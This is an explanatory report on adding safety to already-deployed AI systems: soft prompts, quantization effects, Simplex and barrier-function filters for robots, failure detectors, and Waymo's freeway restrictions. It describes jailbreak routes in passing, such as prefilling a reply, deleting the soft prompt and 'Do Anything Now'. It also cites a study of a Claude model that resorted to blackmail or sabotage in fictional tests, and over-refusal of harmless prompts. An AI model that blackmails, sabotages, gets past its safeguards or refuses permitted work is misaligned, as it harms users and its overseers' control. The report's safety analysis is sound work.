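A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. Ordinary text can only use vectors from a fixed table, one for each token in the vocabulary, but a soft prompt can use any vectors, and training searches for ones that change the model's behaviour as intended. Every later token draws on the soft prompt's vectors at every layer, so they can influence the whole computation. A soft prompt of 100 vectors with 3,000 entries each contains 300,000 numbers, or 0.01% of the size of a 3-billion-parameter model.

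A soft prompt contains too few numbers to teach a model much that is new, but most chat models can already refuse. According to research summarised in *SafeThinker* (2026), ordinary safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, and the model then behaves much as it did before that training. If so, a soft prompt only has to change whether the model starts with an answer or a refusal.

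The same research suggests that an attacker who gets the model past its first few words may meet little further resistance. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models and warned against services that let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Someone who runs an open model on their own phone can also write that beginning, or can delete the soft prompt.

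The table shows how many billions of operations each model needs per token, with 512 tokens of context.

| Main model | Alone | With a guard model | With a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 2.15 | 4.60 | 2.35 |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion | 2.84 | 5.28 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4.55 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 6.24 | 8.68 | 6.80 |

The soft prompt adds 9 to 10%, while the guard model adds 39 to 114%. The soft prompt increases memory use by less than 1%, while the guard model increases it by 30 to 100%.

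Operation counts are only a rough guide to speed on a phone. By the bandwidth rule, the phone in the earlier example would still generate close to 40 tokens a second with a soft prompt, compared with 30 when a guard model ran on every token. A model with a soft prompt can also refuse from the first word, which a guard that checks only finished answers cannot do. The soft prompt could require even less compute, because it is the same in every conversation and the phone could process it once and store the result.

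### What the model gains and loses

The main safety test was HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gave safe answers to 71% of them by itself and to 99% with a guard model. On the Gemma model and the larger Llama, a soft prompt raised the share of safe answers by about 20 percentage points, although the training prompts contained no attacks of this kind.

Other tests showed smaller gains. Alfarra and colleagues report an improvement of more than 5 points for both Llama models on 500 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The improvement was more than 1 point on ordinary prompts from the same collection as the training data. The larger Llama improved more against "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak, going from 37% safe answers to 77%, but almost one attack in four still succeeded.

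Critics can fairly object that the judge in these tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, was a larger version of the 1-billion-parameter guard model that supplied the training signal. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, so training against the smaller guard could improve a model's score from the larger one more than it improves the model's safety. When Alfarra and colleagues repeated the HarmBench test with Granite Guardian, which is from a different family, the gains shrank to 6 points for the smaller Llama and 2.75 for the larger.

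They shrank mostly because Granite Guardian had found far fewer unsafe answers from the original models. It judged 31 of the smaller Llama's 400 answers unsafe before the fix and 7 after it. For the larger Llama, the number fell from 17 to 6. The fix therefore removed about two thirds to three quarters of the answers rated unsafe by a judge that played no part in the training, which is a good result. But Llama Guard rated 29% of the original 1-billion-parameter model's answers unsafe, while Granite Guardian rated only about 8% unsafe, so how much a fix helps depends a great deal on whose standard the maker adopts.

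To measure the losses, Alfarra and colleagues ran the larger Llama on a phone at 4 bits. They tested it on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also counted its refusals on 2,000 harmless prompts. The table includes a second soft prompt, trained with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two systems, which gives a looser bound on behaviour than total variation.

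| Version of the larger Llama | Harmless prompts refused | Instructions followed (IFEval) | Maths problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.3% | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| With a guard model | 35.9% | – | – |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 36.1% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Soft prompt, KL divergence | 84.6% | 67.7% | 45.1% |

The total-variation soft prompt lowered the score on each benchmark by about 4 points, which users might not notice. With it, the model also refused about 180 more of the 2,000 harmless prompts than the original did. The guarded system refused almost the same number, so the training seems to have copied the guard's false alarms along with its correct decisions. In one published example, a user asks how people distributed pirated films 25 years ago. The original model gives a short history, but the model with the soft prompt refuses.

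The KL version shows the risk of relying on standard benchmarks. It followed instructions almost as well as the original but refused five out of six harmless prompts in the separate test. IFEval and GSM8K contain few sensitive prompts, so a maker that checked only those scores could have released the model without noticing the refusals.

The training objective also matters in other ways. Alfarra and colleagues trained soft prompts only to predict the next token, which cut the maths score to 19.3%. When they instead rewarded the model directly for answers that the guard classified as safe, the model kept its usefulness but became only slightly safer on HarmBench.

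### Soft prompts, adapters and steering vectors

Alfarra and colleagues also used the total-variation method to train low-rank adapters and steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed vector that the device adds to the model's internal signals at one layer. The adapters had about as many learned numbers as the soft prompts did, and each method was tested at seven learning rates. At every rate, soft prompts made both Llama models safer than the alternatives did, in some cases beating adapters by more than 20 points. The steering vectors made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe, probably because a single vector can't carry enough information.

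Matching the number of learned values put the adapters at a disadvantage, because it limited their thin matrices to a width of 2 or 3. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) compared a much larger adapter, with 40 million learned values, with a soft prompt of 50 vectors, which had 0.2 million. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter cut toxic output by 73% and the soft prompt by 69%, but the adapter added 24% inference overhead and the soft prompt only 2.5%.

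A maker can avoid the adapter's runtime overhead by merging its correction into the main weights before release, but then has to quantize the model again and send all the weights to the device. For a phone that is already short of capacity, a soft prompt looks like the better choice, unless the model has to learn something it can't yet do.

Soft prompts are harder to combine. Arif and colleagues trained one against toxic language and another against gender bias. The original model had a toxic rate of 100% on a set of difficult prompts, and the toxicity patch alone reduced this to 43%. Averaging the two patches brought the rate back to 100%. When they froze the toxicity patch and trained a new one to follow it, the rate was 83%. The best compromise was to keep training the toxicity patch on the bias problem while mixing in old examples, which gave a toxic rate of 58% and removed most of the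 measured bias.

When a product stays in use for years, each new fault may require the maker to retrain the existing soft prompt on all the earlier faults as well as the new one, and to retest them all.

### Compression can undo safety training

Makers usually train a model at full precision and compress it afterwards, and the compression can damage what the training achieved. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this by compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with several methods, some of which retrain the model to make up for the lost precision. At full precision, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions. After retraining on harmless data, it complied with 16.9% using one such method, LLM-QAT, and 42.3% using another, QLoRA. Its score on a general conversation test hardly changed, from 6.65 at full precision to 6.71 with LLM-QAT and 6.40 with QLoRA. When the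 retraining data were ten harmful examples, compliance after QLoRA reached 85.3%.

Much of this damage probably came from the retraining. The QLoRA model still complied with 41.7% of harmful instructions at 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller. A method that only rounds the weights did less harm, raising compliance from 29.8% to 37.1% in a tougher test with more randomness in the model's choice of words.

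Chen and colleagues repaired the compressed model with a form of distillation. They gave the same prompts to the original and the compressed model, and trained the compressed one to prefer the original's answers to its own. The method updates only the weights that matter most for safety and stores them in the same low-precision format, so the repaired model is no larger. Updating 60% of the weights took 1.2 hours of processor time and reduced compliance to 1.8%, compared with 13.9% when only 20% were updated.

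Compression can make a model more or less compliant. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while a 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer. Of the three models in the study, the Llama lost the least general quality, yet its refusals changed the most when it could begin its reply freely. A small loss of quality therefore doesn't show that a model's safety behaviour is unchanged.

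Deleting weights to save memory is riskier than the targeted pruning described earlier. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the smallest 10 or 20% of weights in small models damaged their refusals more abruptly than quantization did.

A device can also save time by skipping some of a model's layers. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Layer-wise Alignment*, using LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. It processes each picture with a 24-layer image encoder and normally passes the output of a late layer to the language model. The researchers instead passed on the output of earlier layers, which the language model had never received in training, and paired harmless pictures with harmful questions. Averaged over the layers, the model gave harmful answers to between 51% and 65% of the questions in three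 test sets.

Retraining the language model on the earlier layers' output reduced these averages to between 10% and 42%. Bernstein (2025) wrote in the university's news article, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, that the retrained model "reliably refused" dangerous questions, which overstates the result. The averages include versions that nobody would sell, because stopping in the first third of the encoder cut accuracy on ordinary picture questions to about 25%. Stopping in the last third kept accuracy at about 73%, but the retrained model still gave harmful answers to between 4% and 22% of the dangerous questions. Retraining alone therefore left a substantial risk in two of the three tests, even for the versions a maker might use.

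### Training on narrow cases

Training a model to refuse can also make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on these replies, using low-rank adapters. On a separate set of prompts, the rate of successful jailbreaks rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rise for a Llama model was small enough to be due to chance. All three models also lost 4 to 8 points on GSM8K.

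About a third of o1-mini's replies were careful partial answers to sensitive questions, and the smaller models seem to have learned to engage with such questions without learning where to stop. When the training data contained only simple refusals, the rate of successful jailbreaks fell below its original level for Llama and Qwen, to 5.9% and 4.0%. Gemma also improved, but its rate of 12% was still higher than before any training. The losses in maths remained.

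The Qualcomm method should largely avoid the problem with partial answers, because it teaches only one fixed refusal and otherwise reinforces the model's own approved answers. But a model that learns the same refusal for every kind of danger does not learn why a request is dangerous, and may not recognise new kinds.

Anthropic has evidence that safety training works better when the examples include reasons as well as good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

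The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can remove the symptom the test detects while leaving the wider fault in place. The maker then thinks the model is better than it is, and can no longer rely on that test to reveal the fault.

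These experiments used large cloud models acting as agents, and a 3-billion-parameter phone model may not learn as much from reasons. The gains on HarmBench show that a soft prompt can help against attacks it was not trained on, but the smaller gains on jailbreaks suggest that it does so unevenly.

### Testing the version that ships

Supporters of this position can defend it well when the fault is narrow. Even Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a specific problem, such as one known jailbreak. Many retrofits start from such a problem, and a maker with a working fix does not have to wait until it can correct the model's whole character.

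To deal with the damage from compression, supporters of this position propose training and testing the exact version that will run on the device. Alfarra and colleagues trained their soft prompts on models already quantized to 4 bits, so the prompts could adapt to the rounding errors. A maker that retrains the full-precision model instead has to repeat its safety tests on the quantized model, without any layers that will be skipped on the device.

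Average scores can miss changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that quantization flipped between 5% and 13.6% of a model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while average accuracy fell by less than 2%. The maker therefore needs to compare the old and new versions answer by answer, on harmless but sensitive requests as well as harmful ones, using a judge that had no role in the training. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than 1% of some type of request, a tester needs about 300 randomly chosen examples with no failures.

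All this testing weakens the claim that retraining takes few resources, but it mostly uses the maker's resources, not the device's. A soft prompt is also easy to undo. If it causes trouble, the maker can remove it and restore the old model unchanged.

The maker can also combine the soft prompt with a monitor. Alfarra and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model could probably defeat the soft prompt, and they suggest adding a lightweight check while the model runs. A linear probe would be small enough, though the maker would have to train it with the soft prompt in place.

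Machines that move are a harder case. Makers can distil driving and robot models too, as Tesla has done for its older cars, but these models have no equivalent of a chatbot's refusal, which it can give at any moment without hurting anyone. A car that stops responding on a motorway, or a robot arm that freezes while holding something heavy, may cause the accident that the fix should prevent.

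## Third position: surround the learned system with a simple safety controller

The third position is to leave the learned controller as it is and add a small program that overrides it near a dangerous state. A moving machine cannot simply refuse to act, as a chatbot can, but engineers can give it a safe manoeuvre to fall back on. Control engineers who favour this approach argue that nobody has to understand or retrain the neural network, as long as the small program is correct and acts in time.

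*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list without adding, changing or deleting any item, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

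When a command moves a machine, there is often no way to tell whether the command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether a simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterward. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one that uses control laws from the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

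### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a controller's commands while the machine runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the parts work together. In each round of the control loop, the complex controller (here the neural network) proposes a command, and a simple backup controller has a safe response ready, such as full braking. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the proposed command. If it could, a switch passes on the command; otherwise, it passes on the backup's response.

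The monitor has to look ahead because a machine can be undamaged but already too late to save. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep the machine in states from which the backup can still recover.

Take a wheeled robot that must stay 0.5 m from a wall and whose backup brakes at 1 m/s². It needs *v*²/2 metres to stop from a speed of *v*, so at a distance *d* from the wall it can recover if

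*v*²/2 ≤ *d* − 0.5

Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall and the network keeps driving it forward at 1.3 m/s. Stopping takes 0.845 m. At 20 rounds a second, the robot covers 0.065 m per round. One more round would leave 0.935 m before the limit and two would leave 0.87 m, so the monitor allows both. A third would leave 0.805 m, less than the stopping distance, so the switch hands control to the backup, and the robot stops 0.525 m from the wall.

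An aircraft's motion is too complicated for such a short formula, so the monitor simulates the backup's manoeuvre instead. The ground-collision system on F-16 fighters predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The system, which engineers had added to the jets less than two years earlier, recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

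The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger passes, the machine may flip rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller resumes only when the machine is both safe and stable.

The main advantage for a retrofit is that the safety proof covers only the backup, the monitor and the switch. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller, so it should still hold after later updates to the neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the advance proof for the backup, which can then be a neural network too. Instead, the device checks each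 plan at runtime. This saves engineers work but adds computation on the device, which is a disadvantage when its compute is fixed.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch intervenes late and hard. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, by changing a command only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state that is at least zero when the machine is safe, and the filter enforces the rule

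d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a rate constant. The margin *h* may shrink, but the smaller it gets, the more slowly it may do so. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

For the robot near the wall, *h* = *d* − 0.5. This margin shrinks at the speed of approach, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m from the wall may approach at no more than 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 m/s. The limit is 0.5 m/s at 1 m from the wall and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. At 1.5 m, the filter leaves a network command of 0.8 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 1.3 m/s to 1 m/s.

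The brakes limit the choice of α. Following the rule exactly requires a deceleration of α²*h*. At 1.5 m this is 1 m/s², the most this robot's brakes can deliver. With α = 2, the filter would allow 2 m/s there, and the robot would need brakes four times as strong.

Each round takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison. A machine with several motors needs more, because the filter has to find the permitted combination of commands closest to the combination the network output. One method in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) finds it in at most as many passes as there are motors. This bounds the number of operations, but engineers still have to analyse the compiled program to bound the time it takes on a particular chip.

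### Run times and a robot trial

When no formula describes the safe states, a small neural network can learn *h* from data. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) ran such networks on an ESP32-S3, a microcontroller with 512 KB of internal memory. The filter needed only 0.6 to 1.2 KB of working memory. *CyFence* (2025) measured a different kind of check, which compares a car's anti-lock brake commands with computed bounds. The check's slower version calls a mathematics library, and its faster version looks up stored values.

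In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a barrier filter on a robot arm. Five ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm, and another encloses an object the arm must not touch. In each round, the filter looks for a command that keeps the arm clear of the object and is as close as possible to the robot model's own.

| Safety check | Processor | Time per round | Share of the control cycle |
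|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping barrier | ESP32-S3 microcontroller | up to 0.105 ms | 2.6% of 4 ms |
| Pendulum barrier | ESP32-S3 microcontroller | up to 0.522 ms | 13% of 4 ms |
| Anti-lock brake check | low-to-mid-range microcontroller | 0.027 or 0.502 ms | 0.5% or 10% of 5 ms |
| Five-part barrier for a robot arm | 2026 laptop processor | under 2.2 ms in 99% of rounds | 4.4% of 50 ms |

Kamaldar's figures are the longest times in 1,000 runs, not a proven worst case, and the control tests were only simulations. In one, the filter kept a car's projected position within 3.43 m of the lane centre, inside the 3.5 m limit, compared with 13.7 m without it. But in the pendulum test, 1,797 of 25,036 supposedly safe states had no torque that the motor could deliver and that satisfied the rule. A learned barrier is therefore not automatically a checkable program, and Kamaldar did not verify the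 networks.

Agarwal's robot arm carried out four placement tasks while someone moved a bottle or box across its path. It touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. In 3,744 simulated runs for each system, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, while the task completion rate fell only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.4%.

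The filter ran on the laptop's ordinary processor, while the robot model used the graphics processor and took 177 milliseconds to produce each batch of ten commands. Ten filter steps used about 0.2 joules, while the robot model used 7.9 joules per batch. Even on a processor ten times slower, the filter would take less than half of each 50-millisecond round.

### Detectors that read a robot model's internal signals

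A barrier filter keeps a robot's arm away from an obstacle but doesn't stop it from dropping a cup. To catch such failures, researchers have built detectors that work much like the language model probes described under the first position. These detectors build on an observation in *SAFE* (2025) that when a robot model is failing, its internal signals tend to fall into the same region, whatever the task.

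Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a detector with 6.6 million parameters. They used only the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that the detector would learn the warning signs rather than the aftermath. The detector adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 54-millisecond call to the robot model on a graphics processor, or 0.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

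Accuracy here is the share of failures the detector caught by the time they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20%. On simulated tasks of the kinds used in training, the detector scored between 67% and 75%. On entirely new skills it scored 39%, compared with 30% for the better version of *SAFE*. On a real robot it scored 48% on familiar tasks but only 26% on new ones, barely better than chance.

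Podolinsky and colleagues chose the alarm threshold with a statistical test that returns a threshold only if it can guarantee both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated cases, depending on the target. When it did return one, both guarantees held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases.

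As with the monitor for phone agents, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its runs, and the detector catches 60% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 15% of the successful runs. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.05 × 0.60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 17%

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the model's internal signals are from those produced by its training data. It also compares each new plan with the unfinished part of the previous one, because a robot whose plans keep changing is often failing. The detector increases the delay by 1.3% to 2.2% on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card.

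Seligmann and colleagues scored how well the detector caught failures without raising false alarms on six real tasks, where 1 is a perfect score. It scored 0.86 to 1.00 with a 0.9-billion-parameter robot model and 0.63 to 0.96 with a 3.6-billion-parameter one. Detection time ranged from 8% to 49% of a run's length, counting a missed failure as a full run. The detector can miss failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing, such as ignoring an instruction, and the researchers warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

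The system also needs a way to respond to an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues paused the robot and nudged its gripper towards the target, but they showed this in only a few demonstrations. A detector could make a Simplex switch intervene earlier, but with these error rates the backup still has to be safe when no alarm comes.

### Errors in the estimate of the surroundings

The proof behind a safety controller assumes that the controller receives correct measurements. On many machines, these measurements come from the same cameras that the learned controller uses, so glare or a hidden object can cause errors in both controllers at once.

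Agarwal tested the filter in a simulation in which the obstacle moved 30 cm. The arm disturbed the obstacle in 46% of runs without the filter and in 30% when the filter assumed the obstacle had not moved. Tracking the obstacle with a camera cut the rate to 22%, and exact knowledge of its shape and movement cut it to 18%. These rates count any displacement above a millimetre, but even exact knowledge would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. This may be because the filter only approximates the forearm's movement and does not protect the elbow or upper arm. When no command satisfies all its limits, the filter passes on the robot model's original command, whereas a Simplex system would use its backup.

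In 6 of the 624 runs with camera tracking, the model that identifies the hazard named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead of the real hazard.

A wrong measurement can also make a safety controller cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a fault in the F-16's navigation sensors could have made the collision-avoidance system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system will not act if equipment it relies on has failed. The pilot can still fly the jet without it, but a home robot has no pilot, so if it lost its safety controller it would have to stop, provided stopping is safe.

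### Dangers that depend on meaning

A barrier based only on distance and speed would let a robot hand a knife to a child, as long as the robot moved slowly and didn't bump into anything, because the barrier doesn't distinguish a knife from a spoon or a child from an adult. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives the milder example of a robot carrying water over a laptop. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that rules against such actions are hard to derive from geometry because they depend on knowing, for instance, that people are likely to eat blueberries.

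Supporters reply that a slower check can identify what matters in a scene and set the fast filter's limits. Agarwal's system already divides the work this way. One model takes 1.1 seconds to name the hazard and another takes half a second to find it, but both run only once, at the start of a task. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that infers rules from its camera images while it works and enforces them on its movements.

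*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) reports physical experiments in which such a filter restricted a robot arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. The filter also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. However, even a reliable filter cannot prevent a harm that its rules do not cover, and it will enforce the wrong limits if the slow check mistakes the child for an adult.

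Engineers can also train the barrier on examples of a hazard that is hard to describe geometrically. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot pulling on an open bag always spilled the contents without a safety filter. One version of the filter simulated the outcome of each possible movement and ran out of memory beyond 50 movements. Another estimated the danger without simulation and could evaluate thousands in 10 milliseconds.

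An old computer may not have enough memory for this. The model that interprets the scene has to fit in memory alongside the robot's own model, just as a phone's monitor has to fit alongside its agent. If it doesn't fit, the maker can have the robot treat every person as a child and every unknown object as sharp, though this makes the robot less useful.

### Sharing a processor

A filter that needs little computation can still be late if other programs slow it down. This happened in the simulation by Song and colleagues, where the motor controller shared an accelerator with a language model. Running the filter on the CPU avoids the wait for the accelerator, but the two processors often share memory and can compete for access to it. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes this competition on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer.

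*Ripple* (2026) measured the effect on a larger Nvidia chip. A program on the ordinary processor read memory at about 150 GB/s when the graphics processor's data fitted in that processor's cache, and at 85 GB/s when they did not. The control task moved only 2 MB per run, so slower memory should hardly delay it. But building a map of nearby obstacles moved 1.1 GB, which would take about 7 milliseconds at the higher rate and 13 at the lower. The filter might then finish on time but use an outdated map.

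A filter's own calculation also adds delay. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that starts each calculation early enough to allow for this delay. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter kept the craft safe with fewer calculations than one that ran at fixed intervals.

A separate safety processor gives the strongest protection against timing conflicts. Sha proposed putting the simple controller on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so that faults in the operating system cannot affect it. This works for a deployed product only if the product already contains a suitable chip. Kamaldar's measurements suggest that the chip need not be powerful, so a microcontroller that runs the motors or brakes may have room for a filter.

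*CyFence* ran its brake check in a protected area of a single chip. Faulty or hacked software outside that area cannot alter the check, but the check and that software still take turns on the same processor. A software update often cannot separate them any further.

### Certification

A new safety controller may require new certification even if the learned controller stays the same, because the machine's safety now depends on the new controller. The requirements may also have grown since the machine was sold. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version, and that every robot maker had gaps to close. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The standard excludes medical, service and consumer robots,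 according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), so the maker of a home robot cannot use it to show that a retrofit is adequate.

Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as a way to make certification easier. The standards body ASTM based a standard for uncrewed aircraft on Simplex, and the second edition allows other kinds of filter. If a regulator accepts this approach, the maker can concentrate the evidence on the safety controller and update the neural network more freely. But evidence about timing applies to only one chip, so a maker with three generations of computer in use would need to analyse the filter's worst-case timing on each.

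### Conservative limits

The simplest way to handle errors and delays is to widen the safety margin. Suppose the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m and its commands take effect 0.2 seconds late. At up to 1 m/s, the robot can travel 0.2 m in that time, so the filter subtracts 0.3 m from every measured distance. The speed limit at 1.5 m from the wall is then 0.7 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the robot stops when it measures 0.8 m instead of 0.5 m. This adds one subtraction per round.

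The larger drawback is reduced usefulness. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary obstacles, guarding the whole forearm cut the collision rate from 83% to 25%. But the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle and failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

People may also switch off a safety controller that intervenes too often. One F-16 pilot said a single false pull-up would probably be enough. To avoid this, engineers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

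An old robot with poor sensors and slow responses may need safety margins so wide that it can no longer pass through a doorway or work near people. The safety controller then acts as a restriction, and the maker could get much the same result by switching off the function or lowering the robot's top speed.

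## Fourth position: restrict the device or check it from elsewhere

Supporters of the fourth position prefer to keep safety work off the device's own computer. They would either disable the dangerous function until a fix exists, for example by keeping a self-driving car off freeways, or leave it on and have a remote computer or person check the device's decisions. Both approaches use little of the device's memory or processing time.

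A restriction is also quick, because a maker can switch off a function before anyone understands what is wrong with it.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricted its cars repeatedly in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, its driverless cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix a total of six times. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and correct the causes.

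These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

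Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June, before the new software was ready, and installed it between 16 and 29 June. The updated software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed a car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Public rides followed from 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

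In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo released another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its second recall filing, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

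California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy, and the only measure in place was keeping the cars off freeways.

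No public account so far appears to attribute the fault to limited computing power, and the November recall covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the older fifth. The case is evidence about how well restrictions work, but it doesn't show that an old computer was too weak for the fix.

### What the restrictions achieved and what they cost

A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so each full restriction worked while it lasted. But once Waymo lifted the restrictions, cars entered construction zones again, first a month after the April incidents and then in the autumn, after the June recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the autumn incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but a car moving at speed among road workers could easily kill someone.

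A maker therefore needs a good test for deciding when to restore the function. Before the DMV lets Waymo's driverless cars back on freeways, it wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. By the rule given earlier for testing a retrained model, the cars would have to encounter around 30,000 closures without entering one, on the road or in a realistic simulation, to show that they enter fewer than one in 10,000. Waymo can still collect some of these encounters on freeways, where it is testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

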